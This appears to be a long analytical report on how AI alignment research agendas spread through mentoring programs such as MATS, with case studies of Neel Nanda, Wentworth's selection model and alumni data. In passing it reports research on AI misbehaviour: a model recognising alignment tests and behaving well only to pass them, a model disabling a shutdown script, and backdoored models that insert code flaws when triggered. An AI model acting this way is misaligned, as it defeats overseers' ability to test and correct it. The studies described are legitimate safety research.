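Even within interpretability, the easiest projects did not directly address inner alignment. They may still have been a sensible place to begin, since someone who can't explain how a model sorts a list is unlikely to find a hidden goal. But their value as practice depends on people moving on to harder problems. Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers that includes Nanda, later explained that single neurons are often poor units to study because each responds to several unrelated things. Their own list of problems is for the whole field, and many of them, such as finding a sound theory of how to divide a network into parts, would take longer than a summer.

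Little is known about how many people used Nanda's list. Only 12 of the tracker's 339 entries have a name or a link to work next to them, and one person accounts for five of those. The latest is from April 2024. The tracker surely understates the list's use, because people had to report their own work and had little reason to. Many more people may also have read the list than finished anything on it. The tracker doesn't show which explanation is right, so claims that the list built the field rest mostly on people's impressions.

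Courses can steer beginners in the same direction. ARENA has a chapter on interpretability but none on agent foundations. Its interpretability exercises use TransformerLens and cover several of the small models that Nanda's problems build on. Someone who finishes the chapter therefore has the right software, some practice and a list of problems to try next. BlueDot's introductory course once had a module on agent foundations, but according to one critic, it had dropped the module by early 2025.

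Theoretical problems can have easy entry points too. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Suppose a model guards a diamond, and a thief tampers with the camera so the diamond still seems to be there. The model may know the diamond is gone, but training that rewards answers people find convincing could teach it to say the diamond is still there.

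In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that had posed the problem, offered prizes for solutions. Entrants proposed a way to train the model, and the organisers looked for a case in which the method would fail. The contest drew 197 proposals in about two months, and 32 of them won between $5,000 and $20,000. None solved the problem, but an entrant could get a definite reply, and perhaps some money, for a few weeks of work. The number of entries shows that hard theory can attract beginners, but not how many of them stayed.

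Levine's September 2026 survey does something similar for mathematicians with no experience of AI safety. It covers several agendas, including agent foundations, and refers readers to a growing online collection of open problems. Some of these problems come with a small first step. One concerns two programs that can read each other's code and play a game in which each would do better by betraying the other. If each cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will, both cooperate. Levine asks how long the programs must be allowed to search for a proof before this happens. A newcomer can begin by writing two such programs, increasing the search limit and recording when they first cooperate.

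This is much closer to a starter project than "define an agent" is. It still requires more mathematics than examining neurons does. The list is too new for anyone to know whether it will attract people.

### Alice stops and Bob continues

John Wentworth, an agent-foundations researcher who has mentored at MATS, wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most people in the field had come to work on easy problems. He compared them to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because he can see there. Wentworth takes this view of the field as given, referring readers elsewhere for the arguments, and tries to explain how the field got this way.

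The main explanation is a selection effect. Alice and Bob are new researchers who have joined a program or received a small grant. Alice works on ELK for a few months, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He produces some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has not helped with any problem that is likely to matter, but it is easier to see Bob's output than its effect on humanity's survival.

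The effect comes from many people making similar decisions. None of them has to be lazy or dishonest, and Alice's decision may be the right one for her. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 newcomers start on each of two agendas. On the easier one, 60% get a visible result, compared with 20% on the harder one. On both agendas, 80% of people with a result and 20% of those without one continue.

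| | Easier agenda | Harder agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 50 | 50 |
| Get a visible result | 30 | 10 |
| Continue with a result | 24 | 8 |
| Continue without a result | 4 | 8 |
| Remain after one round | 28 | 16 |
| Remain after two rounds | about 16 | about 5 |

The same number of people chose each agenda at the start, but the easier one has 64% of the researchers after one round and about 75% after two. The harder agenda may also look worse than it is. After the first round, half of the people still on it have no result, compared with one in seven on the easier agenda, and a funder who looks only at output could cut support for it.

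The two retention rates differ by 24 percentage points, which is the difference in the chance of getting a result (40 points) multiplied by how much a result raises the chance of staying (60 points). Reducing either factor narrows the gap. If more patient funding let 60% of people without a result continue, 36 people would remain on the easier agenda after one round and 32 on the harder one. If instead a good list of starter projects doubled the harder agenda's success rate to 40%, it would keep 22 people, up from 16.

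The model also assumes that nobody new arrives. If 50 newcomers joined each agenda before every round, with the same chances as everyone else, the numbers would settle at about 64 people on the easier agenda and 24 on the harder one. This kind of selection leaves fewer people on the harder agenda but does not, by itself, empty it. The harder agenda would empty only if fewer people also started on it, which could happen if those who stay become the next mentors.

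Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. Suppose the head of a company wants to be the first to build very powerful AI and consults two safety researchers. One thinks alignment is extremely hard and racing is incompatible with it. The other's views could, with some effort, be read as allowing a race. The company adopts the second researcher's views, or a version that suits it even better. An agenda could grow this way whether or not it offers easy first projects, because the companies that adopt it have the money to hire.

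### Whether easy problems are the right ones

Wentworth accepts that the selection effect would occur even if the easy problems were the right ones, so the model explains why people gather on an agenda but not whether they should. A year later, an anonymous reviewer of the post argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how much progress an extra person can make. The reviewer agreed that people sometimes choose problems only because they are easy, but attributed most of the post to Wentworth's preference for research that resembles physics.

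In the invented example, the easier agenda produces 30 results from 50 people and the harder one produces 10. If the results represent real progress, Bob is right to stay, and a newcomer would do more good on the harder agenda only if each result there were worth more than three times as much, leaving aside how many people already work on each agenda. If Bob's results don't help with any important problem, it doesn't matter how many there are, and counting them doesn't show whether they help.

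The AI researcher Leo Gao argued for patience by pointing to early neural networks, which led to today's models even though critics were right about many of their flaws. The critics said these systems only matched patterns and made no progress on real language understanding. Gao added that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. A large amount of weak research therefore doesn't by itself show that a field has gone wrong.

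Wentworth replied that poor work was normal, but that in alignment the poor work also spread most successfully. Gao disputed that alignment was different, saying that for a long time the most popular ideas in AI had not been the ones that worked. GPT-2, for example, was unpopular with many academics. This makes an agenda's popularity weaker evidence for or against its value, since a crowded agenda could be a fad or an early success.

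Interpretability was a partial exception to Wentworth's complaint. In the same exchange, Wentworth said that about 90% of it was poor, but that the pressures on it did not seem too bad and that it might plausibly solve the core problems given ten times as long. Interpretability had the most developed starter projects, yet it was one of the agendas Wentworth criticised least. So even Wentworth, who thinks easy entry and useful research usually don't go together, seems to accept that they can.

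Other critics worried about people who, unlike Alice, stay too long. One commenter guessed that alignment researchers had lost as much by persisting with unproductive approaches as by choosing easy ones. Theorists disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are, so many of them must be wrong, and someone who sticks with a hard problem for years may have picked an irrelevant one. In the invented example, more patient funding would keep all eight people who continue on the harder agenda without a result, and they could include both the next great theorist and several people who should have stopped.

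### Flinching and the people recruited

Wentworth's selection model concerns who stays, but he also claims in the post that individual newcomers turn away from hard problems almost as soon as they see them. In his example, Carol is studying ELK when she realises that a model could tamper with the sensors that people use to check it. In extreme cases nobody could detect the failure, so trial and error would not work. She wonders for a few seconds whether there is a solution that doesn't need accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier.

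Carol may then justify her work by saying that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that partial progress is still useful, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems that can solve the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

This would need a different remedy. More patient funding might keep Alice on the hard problem, since she has understood it and would continue if she could. It would do little for Carol, who would spend the extra time on the easier problem. The claim is also harder to test. Wentworth treats Carol's justifications as excuses that she would replace if someone argued her out of one, but each may be correct, and a researcher who had thought carefully and chosen the easier problem for good reasons would give the same ones.

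Wentworth offers little evidence beyond personal observation. The closest thing to an experiment is a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. Wentworth had heard that participants reliably introduced unjustified assumptions and then declared the puzzle impossible without them. That suggests the habit is real, but puzzles have known solutions and open research problems may not. One commenter doubted that Carol's reaction was common, since researchers can earn respect by pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that people used to admit that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to make a living.

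Wentworth thought the main source of new alignment researchers had been university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These clubs attracted fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who lacked the background to find a way into the hard problems. Wentworth thought that finding one took roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that physicists who took up alignment should form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

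The figures for MATS don't fit this picture well. According to a reply that drew on the program's records, undergraduates made up only about 20% of fellows in roughly the previous four cohorts, and about half of accepted fellows were working professionals. In the latest application round, more applicants had come through personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, the forum LessWrong and 80,000 Hours than through AI safety student groups. MATS reported similar figures for summer 2023, when 30% of fellows were students of any kind and 13% already had a PhD. Among applicants to the cohort before summer 2026, MATS reported that 28% were at doctoral level.

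These numbers are evidence against the claim that the program mostly takes undergraduates from student clubs. They are weaker evidence about whether its fellows know enough to work on the hardest problems. Wentworth does not think that a doctorate in machine learning gives the same general technical skill as one in physics, and MATS has not published how many fellows have the kind of mathematics he has in mind. A fellow who applied after a few years in industry may have first heard about alignment at a student club. MATS is also only one program, near the end of the usual path, so its fellows may differ from the many people who start.

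Some readers who agreed that the field neglects hard problems doubted that recruiting physicists would solve this. One thought the most important quality was a willingness to remain confused, perhaps for years without publishable results. Wentworth answered that physicists' main advantage was the range of applied mathematics they could draw on, and that motivated people could in principle learn most of it on their own. But if a long period without results is unavoidable, better recruits would still face the pressure that made Alice leave.

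A physics PhD student asked in the comments whether to apply to MATS. One person advised against it because they expected the program to push the student towards easy problems, both during the fellowship and afterwards. Another thought even a useless project would be worth doing, because the student would meet people with different views and could change direction later. They disagreed about whether fellows tend to keep working on the kind of problem they start with, which data on fellows' later work could show.

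### Data that would test the model

A good test of the selection model would follow newcomers on several agendas for a few years. It would record each person's ability at the start, their first agenda, whether they had a visible result by the end of the program, and what they were working on a year or two later. The model predicts that success rates differ between agendas, and that people with a result are more likely to stay than equally able people without one. Researchers would also have to ask people why they left, since a change of direction like Alice's looks the same in the data as leaving for a better job.

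MATS already has much of this data, including applications, mentors' evaluations, reviews of fellows' research, publications and an alumni survey. The published analysis does not link these records to the agenda each fellow started on or the one they work on now, so it can't test the model's main predictions.

For every cohort except the latest, the publication table divides fellows into two groups, which appear to be those who finished after the main program and those who went on to the extension. Over those four cohorts, 134 of 179 fellows in the apparent extension groups had published (75%), compared with 69 of 116 in the others (59%). The difference could arise because a visible result helped people to continue, or because several more months of funded research helped them to publish. The table doesn't show which came first.

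Controlling for ability would be difficult even with the full records. Application data explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' evaluations. The separate scores within those evaluations mostly rise and fall together. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow affects every score. A mentor who was pleased with a fellow's paper may therefore rate everything about that fellow highly, so the rating would partly measure the result it was supposed to predict. The alumni survey has a different problem, because alumni who stayed in the field are more likely to answer it.

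Testing for flinching would need a different kind of study. Researchers could ask newcomers to record which problems they considered and why they dropped them, then give some of them a worked example of how to begin on a hard one. If the newcomers who got the example stayed with hard problems more often than the rest, a missing starting point would explain the dropped problems better than a lack of ability. Levine's list may offer a rougher test. If problems with a small first computation attract more mathematicians than comparable problems without one, and some of those mathematicians are still working on the harder versions two years later, then agent foundations has been short of starter projects as well as suitable people.

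## How prominent mentors found lines of research

Neel Nanda wrote the best-known list of beginners' problems in interpretability and created the software library that many beginners use. He has also supervised about 60 MATS fellows, some of whom now run teams or mentor fellows themselves. If any mentor has had a founder effect on alignment research, it is probably him. Mechanistic interpretability is therefore a good case for studying how much one mentor can influence an agenda, although it is unlikely to be typical.

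### How Nanda entered the field

Nanda took up mechanistic interpretability after Chris Olah had already looked inside image-recognition models and found neurons that responded to curves, and others that responded to all kinds of pictures connected with Donald Trump. In a two-part interview with 80,000 Hours in 2025, Nanda recalled that he had always heard neural networks were inscrutable, but Olah's work made him think people might come to understand them fully.

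After university, Nanda spent a year doing three AI safety internships, none of which he enjoyed very much. Olah then offered him a job at Anthropic, where he was about the fourth person on the interpretability team. He later joined Google DeepMind, expecting to be an individual researcher, but the leader of its mechanistic interpretability team stepped down within months and Nanda took over. At the time of the interview he was 26, had no PhD and led about eight people.

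When 80,000 Hours asked Nanda how he had done so much so early, he said "it's mostly luck". Someone who joins a small, fast-growing field can quickly become one of its most experienced people, for reasons that have little to do with ability. This can also start a founder effect, because a person with a year or two of experience is then among the best mentors available, and the next newcomers learn that person's version of the subject.

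Nanda also enjoyed supervising, which he thought many researchers did only grudgingly. He believed he could have much more impact by improving the work of 10 or 20 other people. Since the field was short of mentors, his willingness to teach may have mattered as much as his research.

### A stream with a wide reach

Applicants to Nanda's stream spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem and send him a report. They can choose any problem, but he suggests many and has said he prefers applications that match his interests. The best 32 or so join a five-week online phase, with three weeks of preparation and short exercises followed by a two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda then picks about eight of them for the main MATS program, based largely on their sprints.

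The number of people he takes into this phase has changed little. In winter 2023-24 he took 30, of whom 10 became fellows, and another 14 attended knowing they could not continue. For summer 2026 he planned to take about 32, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms.

Nanda therefore trains about four times as many people as he takes on as fellows, and many of the others stay in the field. In summer 2025, five people who didn't advance past his online phase found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten turn their sprints into papers. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow who now has his own stream, also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Some unsuccessful applicants even told Nanda they had enjoyed the 12 hours enough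 to want a research career.

Pairing fellows makes a large stream manageable. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, so eight fellows take six hours. In Abram Demski's agent foundations stream, the default is an hour a week with each fellow plus a two-hour group meeting, which would come to ten hours for eight fellows. Nanda's fellows tend to stay on after the main program. He told 80,000 Hours that he had about 16 at once as a result, which was "kind of an issue".

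In meetings with his fellows, Nanda mainly contributes what he calls research taste, good intuitions about which problem to choose, which experiment to run and when to give up. He often doesn't read their code. Taste takes years to develop because a researcher may not learn for months whether a project was a good idea, but an experienced person can apply it in minutes. Nanda therefore advises beginners to learn the other skills first and, ideally, to rely on a mentor's taste in the meantime.

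This makes good use of a mentor's time, and it also spreads one person's opinions. A beginner can usually tell within hours whether a piece of code works, but may work on a question for a year before they can tell whether their mentor is right that it matters.

### How much of the growth was due to Nanda

By August 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. Seven of his former fellows did interpretability research at leading AI companies. One of them, Conmy, runs DeepMind's applied interpretability team. Two other former fellows led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. There does not seem to be a public list of where the other 40 or so work.

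Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, said that mechanistic interpretability had grown from perhaps a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years, and counted Nanda among the few people most responsible for the growth. If the field has 300 people, Nanda's 60 fellows would be at most a fifth of it, and some of them have probably left. His online phase, teaching materials and software have reached many more people, but nobody has measured how many of them became researchers as a result.

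Olah was one of several other causes. His research drew Nanda to the field, and Nanda got his start on Olah's team at Anthropic. Olah therefore deserves part of any credit for Nanda's fellows, some of whom might have found Olah's work without Nanda.

Hiring was another factor. Anthropic's interpretability team grew from about four people to more than 25, and DeepMind and OpenAI also employed interpretability researchers. Before a careers fair in winter 2023-24, MATS asked fellows which organisations they wanted to meet, and the 23 who replied most often named those three companies. Nanda thought this was reasonable because so many of the cohort worked on interpretability and the companies had some of the best teams. A critic of the program's mix of research suspected that some fellows had also chosen interpretability because they wanted to work at those companies.

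Interpretability also attracts people for its own sake. Nanda's team at DeepMind thought that safety researchers who liked experimental science had tended to be drawn to it. Nanda was delighted when he worked out how a small model did modular addition. A reader who felt the same delight might have taken up interpretability no matter who was teaching it.

A case history can establish that Olah's work came before Nanda's and that Nanda's stream came before Conmy's. It can also show how influence could plausibly have passed from one person to another, since Nanda chose the people, suggested the problems and helped to judge the results. But it can't show how many people would be working on interpretability if Nanda had taken a job in finance, as he nearly did.

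How many people Nanda added to interpretability depends on what his 60 fellows would have done otherwise. If half of them would have entered the field anyway, through a PhD, a company or another mentor, then he added 30 people and changed only how the other 30 worked and perhaps how good they were. MATS asked its winter 2023-24 fellows what they would have done without the program, and only eight said mentored alignment research. That suggests the program brought in people who would otherwise have had no mentor, at least for a while. But MATS asked only about that winter, not about their whole careers, and it did not publish separate answers for Nanda's stream.

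### Sparse autoencoders and a change of view

For several years Nanda hoped that researchers could eventually reverse-engineer a whole model, or at least everything important in it. By mid-2024, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, he had become more pessimistic about this. His team's experience with sparse autoencoders later strengthened the case for pessimism.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to work around the problem that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Ideally, each item matches one concept that a person can recognise. Anthropic used the method to find an item for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, and strengthening that item made Claude bring up the bridge constantly. If the dictionary were complete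 and accurate, many other problems in interpretability would become much easier.

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and six colleagues, including Nanda and Conmy, reported a practical test of how well the method could detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detector had not seen in training. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to labelled examples of a model's internal numbers. Partly because of this, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

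Other tests had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which Nanda co-authored, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found several uses for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that looked promising until they tried simpler methods, which did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that this happened repeatedly and admitted that "we really wanted SAEs to win". *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

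Sparse autoencoders have had successes too, and one of Nanda's favourites is directly relevant to inner alignment. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and a team with a sparse autoencoder finished first. One of the experimenters later noted that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well, so the experiment was weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it first seemed. Nanda's team still considered them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

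In December 2025 the team announced a wider shift to what it called pragmatic interpretability. It had given up the goal of nearly complete reverse-engineering. It would start from a problem that mattered for the safety of very capable AI, find a task on current models that gave measurable evidence of progress, and try the simplest methods first.

Its main example came from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its internal state that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This partly repaired the safety test, though it didn't explain how the whole model worked.

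In another example, the DeepMind team looked at why a model sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers didn't need to look inside the model. They read its written reasoning and saw that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied.

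The team justified its change by considering the marginal value of another researcher. It thought some researchers should still pursue basic science, though its members disagreed about how many. But it expected basic science to attract more people than its value justified because researchers find it so appealing, so the next person would usually do more good on practical problems. This reasoning could correct a founder effect, and one of the people most likely to have caused such an effect put it forward.

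### What his stream and former fellows do now

Nanda's new fellows took up his new direction almost at once. Applicants in 2025 learned that he was now fairly pessimistic about complete reverse-engineering, and he changed his list of suggested problems to match. MATS describes his current work as studying the high-level properties of models, which he calls "model biology", and using interpretability for practical safety problems such as monitoring. A fellow might try to detect deception or find out why a model did something that looked dangerous.

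Some former fellows do similar work. *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* lists a call from Conmy and Nanda for researchers to join DeepMind's applied interpretability work. Conmy's team tries to develop methods that DeepMind can use in its products, where a monitor must be cheap to run and rarely raise false alarms. In his MATS stream, Conmy has fellows compare interpretability methods with simpler ones on safety problems. Joshua Engels, who worked with Nanda at MATS and co-wrote the paper on sparse autoencoders, left his PhD early to join Nanda's team.

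These examples come mostly from people who stayed close to Nanda, so they are weak evidence about people who didn't. A former fellow at another company may have changed direction for different reasons or kept to the older approach. The cohort figures are better evidence of whether the whole field's research mix has shifted since Nanda changed his mind.

Nanda's team credited several people with reaching parts of this view earlier, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt. Another researcher had published reasons for leaving mechanistic interpretability about a year before the announcement. So if a former fellow became more pragmatic in 2025, Nanda may have persuaded them, but they may also have read the others or seen the same disappointing results.

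### Did the field defer to famous people?

A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, who had left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, thanked Nanda for publicly changing course. The critic then argued that the community had worshipped geniuses, especially Olah. Mechanistic interpretability had dominated for years, and the critic thought its disappointing results were entirely foreseeable.

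Many readers disagreed, to the critic's surprise. One who thought the charge fair said it applied to society in general, and that admiring people can help others find their own motivation. This reader added that people sometimes become famous for a change that would have happened without them. Another replied that a few people achieve far more than the rest. If so, it makes sense to give them extra attention, and a prominent researcher can draw a crowd without anyone having stopped thinking.

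Nanda told 80,000 Hours that it had been right to find out how far the ambitious approach could go, even though it had not worked out very well. That justifies having some people on the agenda, but it doesn't explain why there were so many. His own team later thought the field had put too much into sparse autoencoders.

The way the change came about fits both accounts. Much of the evidence against sparse autoencoders came from people who had hoped they would work, including Nanda and his colleagues, which is evidence of the field's independence. A community that simply revered its founders would have been less likely to run those tests or publish the results. But critics had made similar arguments for years and got much less attention than Nanda did when he agreed with them.

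To tell whether researchers were persuaded by evidence or deferred to Nanda, someone would need to know when each of them changed their mind. If many moved after the negative results but before Nanda announced his conclusions, evidence probably persuaded them. If they moved only after his announcement, and people who knew him moved first, deference would be more likely. Nanda evidently thinks some deference exists. He refuses to publicly estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe because he thinks people anchor too much on what prominent figures say, even outside their expertise.

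Another risk is that newcomers will follow Nanda too closely in the new direction. The researcher Richard Ngo worried that a generation of safety researchers had stopped trying to understand intelligence at a fundamental level. He argued that older researchers who gave up on that goal at least knew what they were abandoning, but newcomers might never learn that they could aim for it. He considered interpretability and agent foundations almost the only parts of AI safety that were reliably good. Rohin Shah, Nanda's manager at DeepMind, replied that most progress in the world comes from less fundamental work, and that such work could substantially reduce the risk from AI.

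Ngo's concern applies especially to fellowships. New fellows who have learned only the pragmatic approach can't compare Nanda's arguments with years of other work, as an experienced researcher can, and they may teach only that approach to the next group.

### Two other agendas

Singular learning theory began with far fewer people. It is a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many internal settings produce the same behaviour. Roughly, it predicts that learning favours solutions that a wide range of settings can produce. Researchers hope to use it to tell what a model has learned, including whether two models with the same test scores learned different things.

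Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who work on the theory, both first mentored at MATS in winter 2023-24. According to MATS, Hoogland is now executive director of Timaeus, the alumni-founded organisation that works on the theory. Timaeus launched only a few months before that cohort began, so it developed alongside the supply of mentors rather than growing out of the two men's mentoring there.

Nanda taught many people who could then apply to teams at large companies. Singular learning theory had no such employers, so its few leaders had to found an organisation, which can pay researchers after a fellowship ends and keep a small agenda going between cohorts. MATS has not published how many fellows have worked on the theory, so it is hard to say how much the program contributed beyond helping to train the founders.

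Agent foundations lost its largest employer in 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ended its work on the agenda. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had pioneered agent foundations, but its leaders came to believe that technical research was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. The institute put its effort into policy and public communication instead.

Some MATS alumni at MIRI changed focus when it did. Peter Barnett had worked there on a more experimental form of agent foundations, then turned to technical governance, which studies questions such as how to verify that AI developers are keeping to agreed limits. Lisa Thiergart also moved into technical governance at MIRI, having worked in Alex Turner's MATS stream on steering a language model by changing its internal state. According to Turner, Thiergart went on to lead research at MIRI and now holds a senior post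 with the SL5 Task Force, which works on security for AI systems. Thiergart's first agenda at MATS therefore had little visible effect on what came later, compared with changes of employer.

Newcomers can still learn agent foundations, even though its main employer has gone, because Demski, who used to work at MIRI, takes fellows at MATS. But they have fewer places to work afterwards. A mentor can sustain a line of research in a training program for years without being able to make it grow.

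MIRI's decision also clearly rested on a judgment about the agenda's value. Its leaders decided that the research could not succeed in time, although they had more invested in it than almost anyone. Whether an agenda can succeed in time is a broader question than how much one more researcher would add. Someone could agree with MIRI about the odds and still think that agent foundations, with so few people left, was the best place for a talented mathematician.

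Comparing the three agendas suggests that employers matter as well as mentors, but it can't show which matters more. Interpretability had both, along with good tools and easy first projects. Agent foundations was harder to enter, and some of its leading figures had lost faith in it. With only three agendas that differ in so many ways, almost any one difference could explain the result.

All three also have well-known founders, which is partly why there is a record to examine. A fair comparison would include prominent people who tried to build up an agenda and failed, but they are harder to find. Ngo and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance mentors whom MATS supported in winter 2022-23, come close. Both were well known, but neither kept any fellows after the initial training. Their prominence gave MATS a reason to invite them, but their agenda could not have gained fellows without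 places in the program.

### Evan Hubinger and model organisms

Evan Hubinger was MATS's only mentor at the start, so he had a better chance than anyone to leave a founder effect on the program. In winter 2023-24 he was one of seven mentors who had returned from earlier cohorts, and MATS described his fellows' research as evaluations of alignment. In 2026, MATS gave "Evan" as an example of someone who might pitch a project in the megastream, whose subjects include model organisms.

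Hubinger has also led prominent research on deliberately misaligned models. In an Anthropic experiment published in 2024, he and his colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Hubinger's early fellows had mostly reasoned about the problem of a model that behaves well in training and differently later, and the experiment gave researchers a concrete version of it.

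There is not enough public evidence to conclude that Hubinger taught the first fellows about deceptive models and that they went on to build the field that studies them. MATS has not published a list of his former fellows with their later work, and many other researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research propose projects in the megastream. Model organisms may also have become popular because language models had become good enough for the experiments to work.

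Hubinger's case shows more clearly that a founder's methods can change too. Four years after mentoring the theory-only pilot, Hubinger was best known for experiments, and most MATS applicants chose the Empirical track. If Hubinger's early influence lasted, it shaped the problem people worked on more than the methods they used.

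## Where fellows go, and who becomes the next mentor

An agenda can supply its own future mentors only if enough of its fellows stay in AI safety, keep working on that agenda and eventually supervise others. Fellowship programs and outside researchers have published several estimates of how many fellows stay in the field, but very little about how many stayed with the agenda they trained in or became mentors.

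### How many stay in AI safety

The best-known estimate comes from MATS, which says about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. In a 2025 call for applications, MATS applied the figure only to alumni who had graduated before that year. Ryan Kidd later applied it to all 446 fellows, although some of the most recent were probably still in the program's extension. He told The Cognitive Revolution that this 80% had found "permanent jobs in AI safety", then added that some were independent researchers living on grants. The figure therefore includes researchers whose grants may run out in six months as well as employees of Anthropic.

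In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programs, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Only 72 of about 157 alumni (46%) responded, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if no nonrespondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. The true figure is surely well inside that range, and probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

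MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each of its alumni worked, so its later figure may not depend on who answered a survey. It doesn't seem to have published the individual results or its definition of safety work.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay also arrived at about 80%, using LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships. Clay extracted some of the data with AI tools and judged whether each person worked in AI safety without using a formal definition. The dataset leaves out anyone who didn't list their fellowship on LinkedIn and includes some people who were still in a program. Clay's figure is only partly independent of MATS's, since 218 of the 647 people had been MATS fellows.

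More than a fifth of the people in Clay's dataset (139) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 had done one afterwards. Fellows were much more likely to do another after ERA (20%) than after MATS (7%). Clay thought it inefficient for so many people to repeat a late-stage program, but a commenter replied that changing careers might take some people six months instead of three. A second fellowship also gives someone a second mentor and a chance to change agenda. Clay didn't record agendas, so we can't tell from the data how many people did.

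Neither source gives a full breakdown of employers. Clay found that most of those still in AI safety worked at nonprofits, and estimated that about 30 people worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. MATS has said that more than 200 of its alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND, Redwood Research and a few other organisations. It did not say how many work at each, though those numbers would help show which agendas gain researchers.

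MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The published results look unreliable. The cohorts in the table add up to 101 of 106 people (95%) working at an AI safety organisation and 86 (81%) at a leading AI company. Someone on a company's safety team could count as both, but 81% is hard to reconcile with Clay's finding that most alumni work at nonprofits. The columns may record something broader than a person's current job, or the answers may be miscoded. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound.

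A smaller follow-up had less encouraging results. MATS contacted fellows about five months after its spring 2024 extension and heard from 18 of the 36. Eleven worked full-time on AI safety, four did some safety-related work and three had no paid work. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person got a technical job at such a company, but not in safety.

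The gap between 61% in this group and the usual 80% is only three people, and some of the 18 may have found safety jobs later. But MATS picked this group from 50 applicants to the extension, so they were not the weakest fellows in the cohort. Many seem to have spent their first months after MATS on grants or in PhD programs, and few people in either position can offer places to new fellows right away.

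### Staying on the same agenda

There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how many fellows stay on the agenda they trained in. The estimates above count an interpretability fellow who now works on AI policy as a success. That is reasonable for measuring the size of the field, but it doesn't show whether a mentor's agenda gained a researcher.

The individual cases point both ways. On its home page, MATS profiles 13 alumni, nine of whom name a mentor. At least three of the nine still do similar work:

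- Cody Rushing works on AI control with Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research.
- Joseph Bloom, a former fellow of Neel Nanda, leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute that works partly on interpretability.
- Naci Cankaya studied AI hardware and its supply chains, and now works on ways to verify how countries develop and use AI.

At least two fellows have clearly moved away from their mentors' agendas. Thomas Larsen trained with the agent-foundations researchers John Wentworth and Nate Soares, then founded a policy advocacy group and later joined the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts. Jesse Hoogland trained in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI and later helped found an organisation that works on singular learning theory.

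The other four are harder to classify. Nina Panickssery, for example, also trained with Hubinger, but her best-known paper from that time is about steering a language model by changing its internal state. She then joined Anthropic, where Hubinger works. She may have stayed with her mentor's problem, her own method, both or neither, depending on how narrowly one defines an agenda. MATS chose these profiles to advertise the program, so we can't use them to estimate how many alumni stay. But four of the nine work with their mentor's organisation, or with one their mentor later joined, which suggests that many fellows stay close to their mentor's colleagues even when their subject changes.

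The 2024 survey asked about career plans as well as current work. MATS noted that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among people who planned to continue in research, but didn't say how many of them had trained in it. One respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic and work on model organisms. Another was thinking of moving into governance because so few people there had technical experience.

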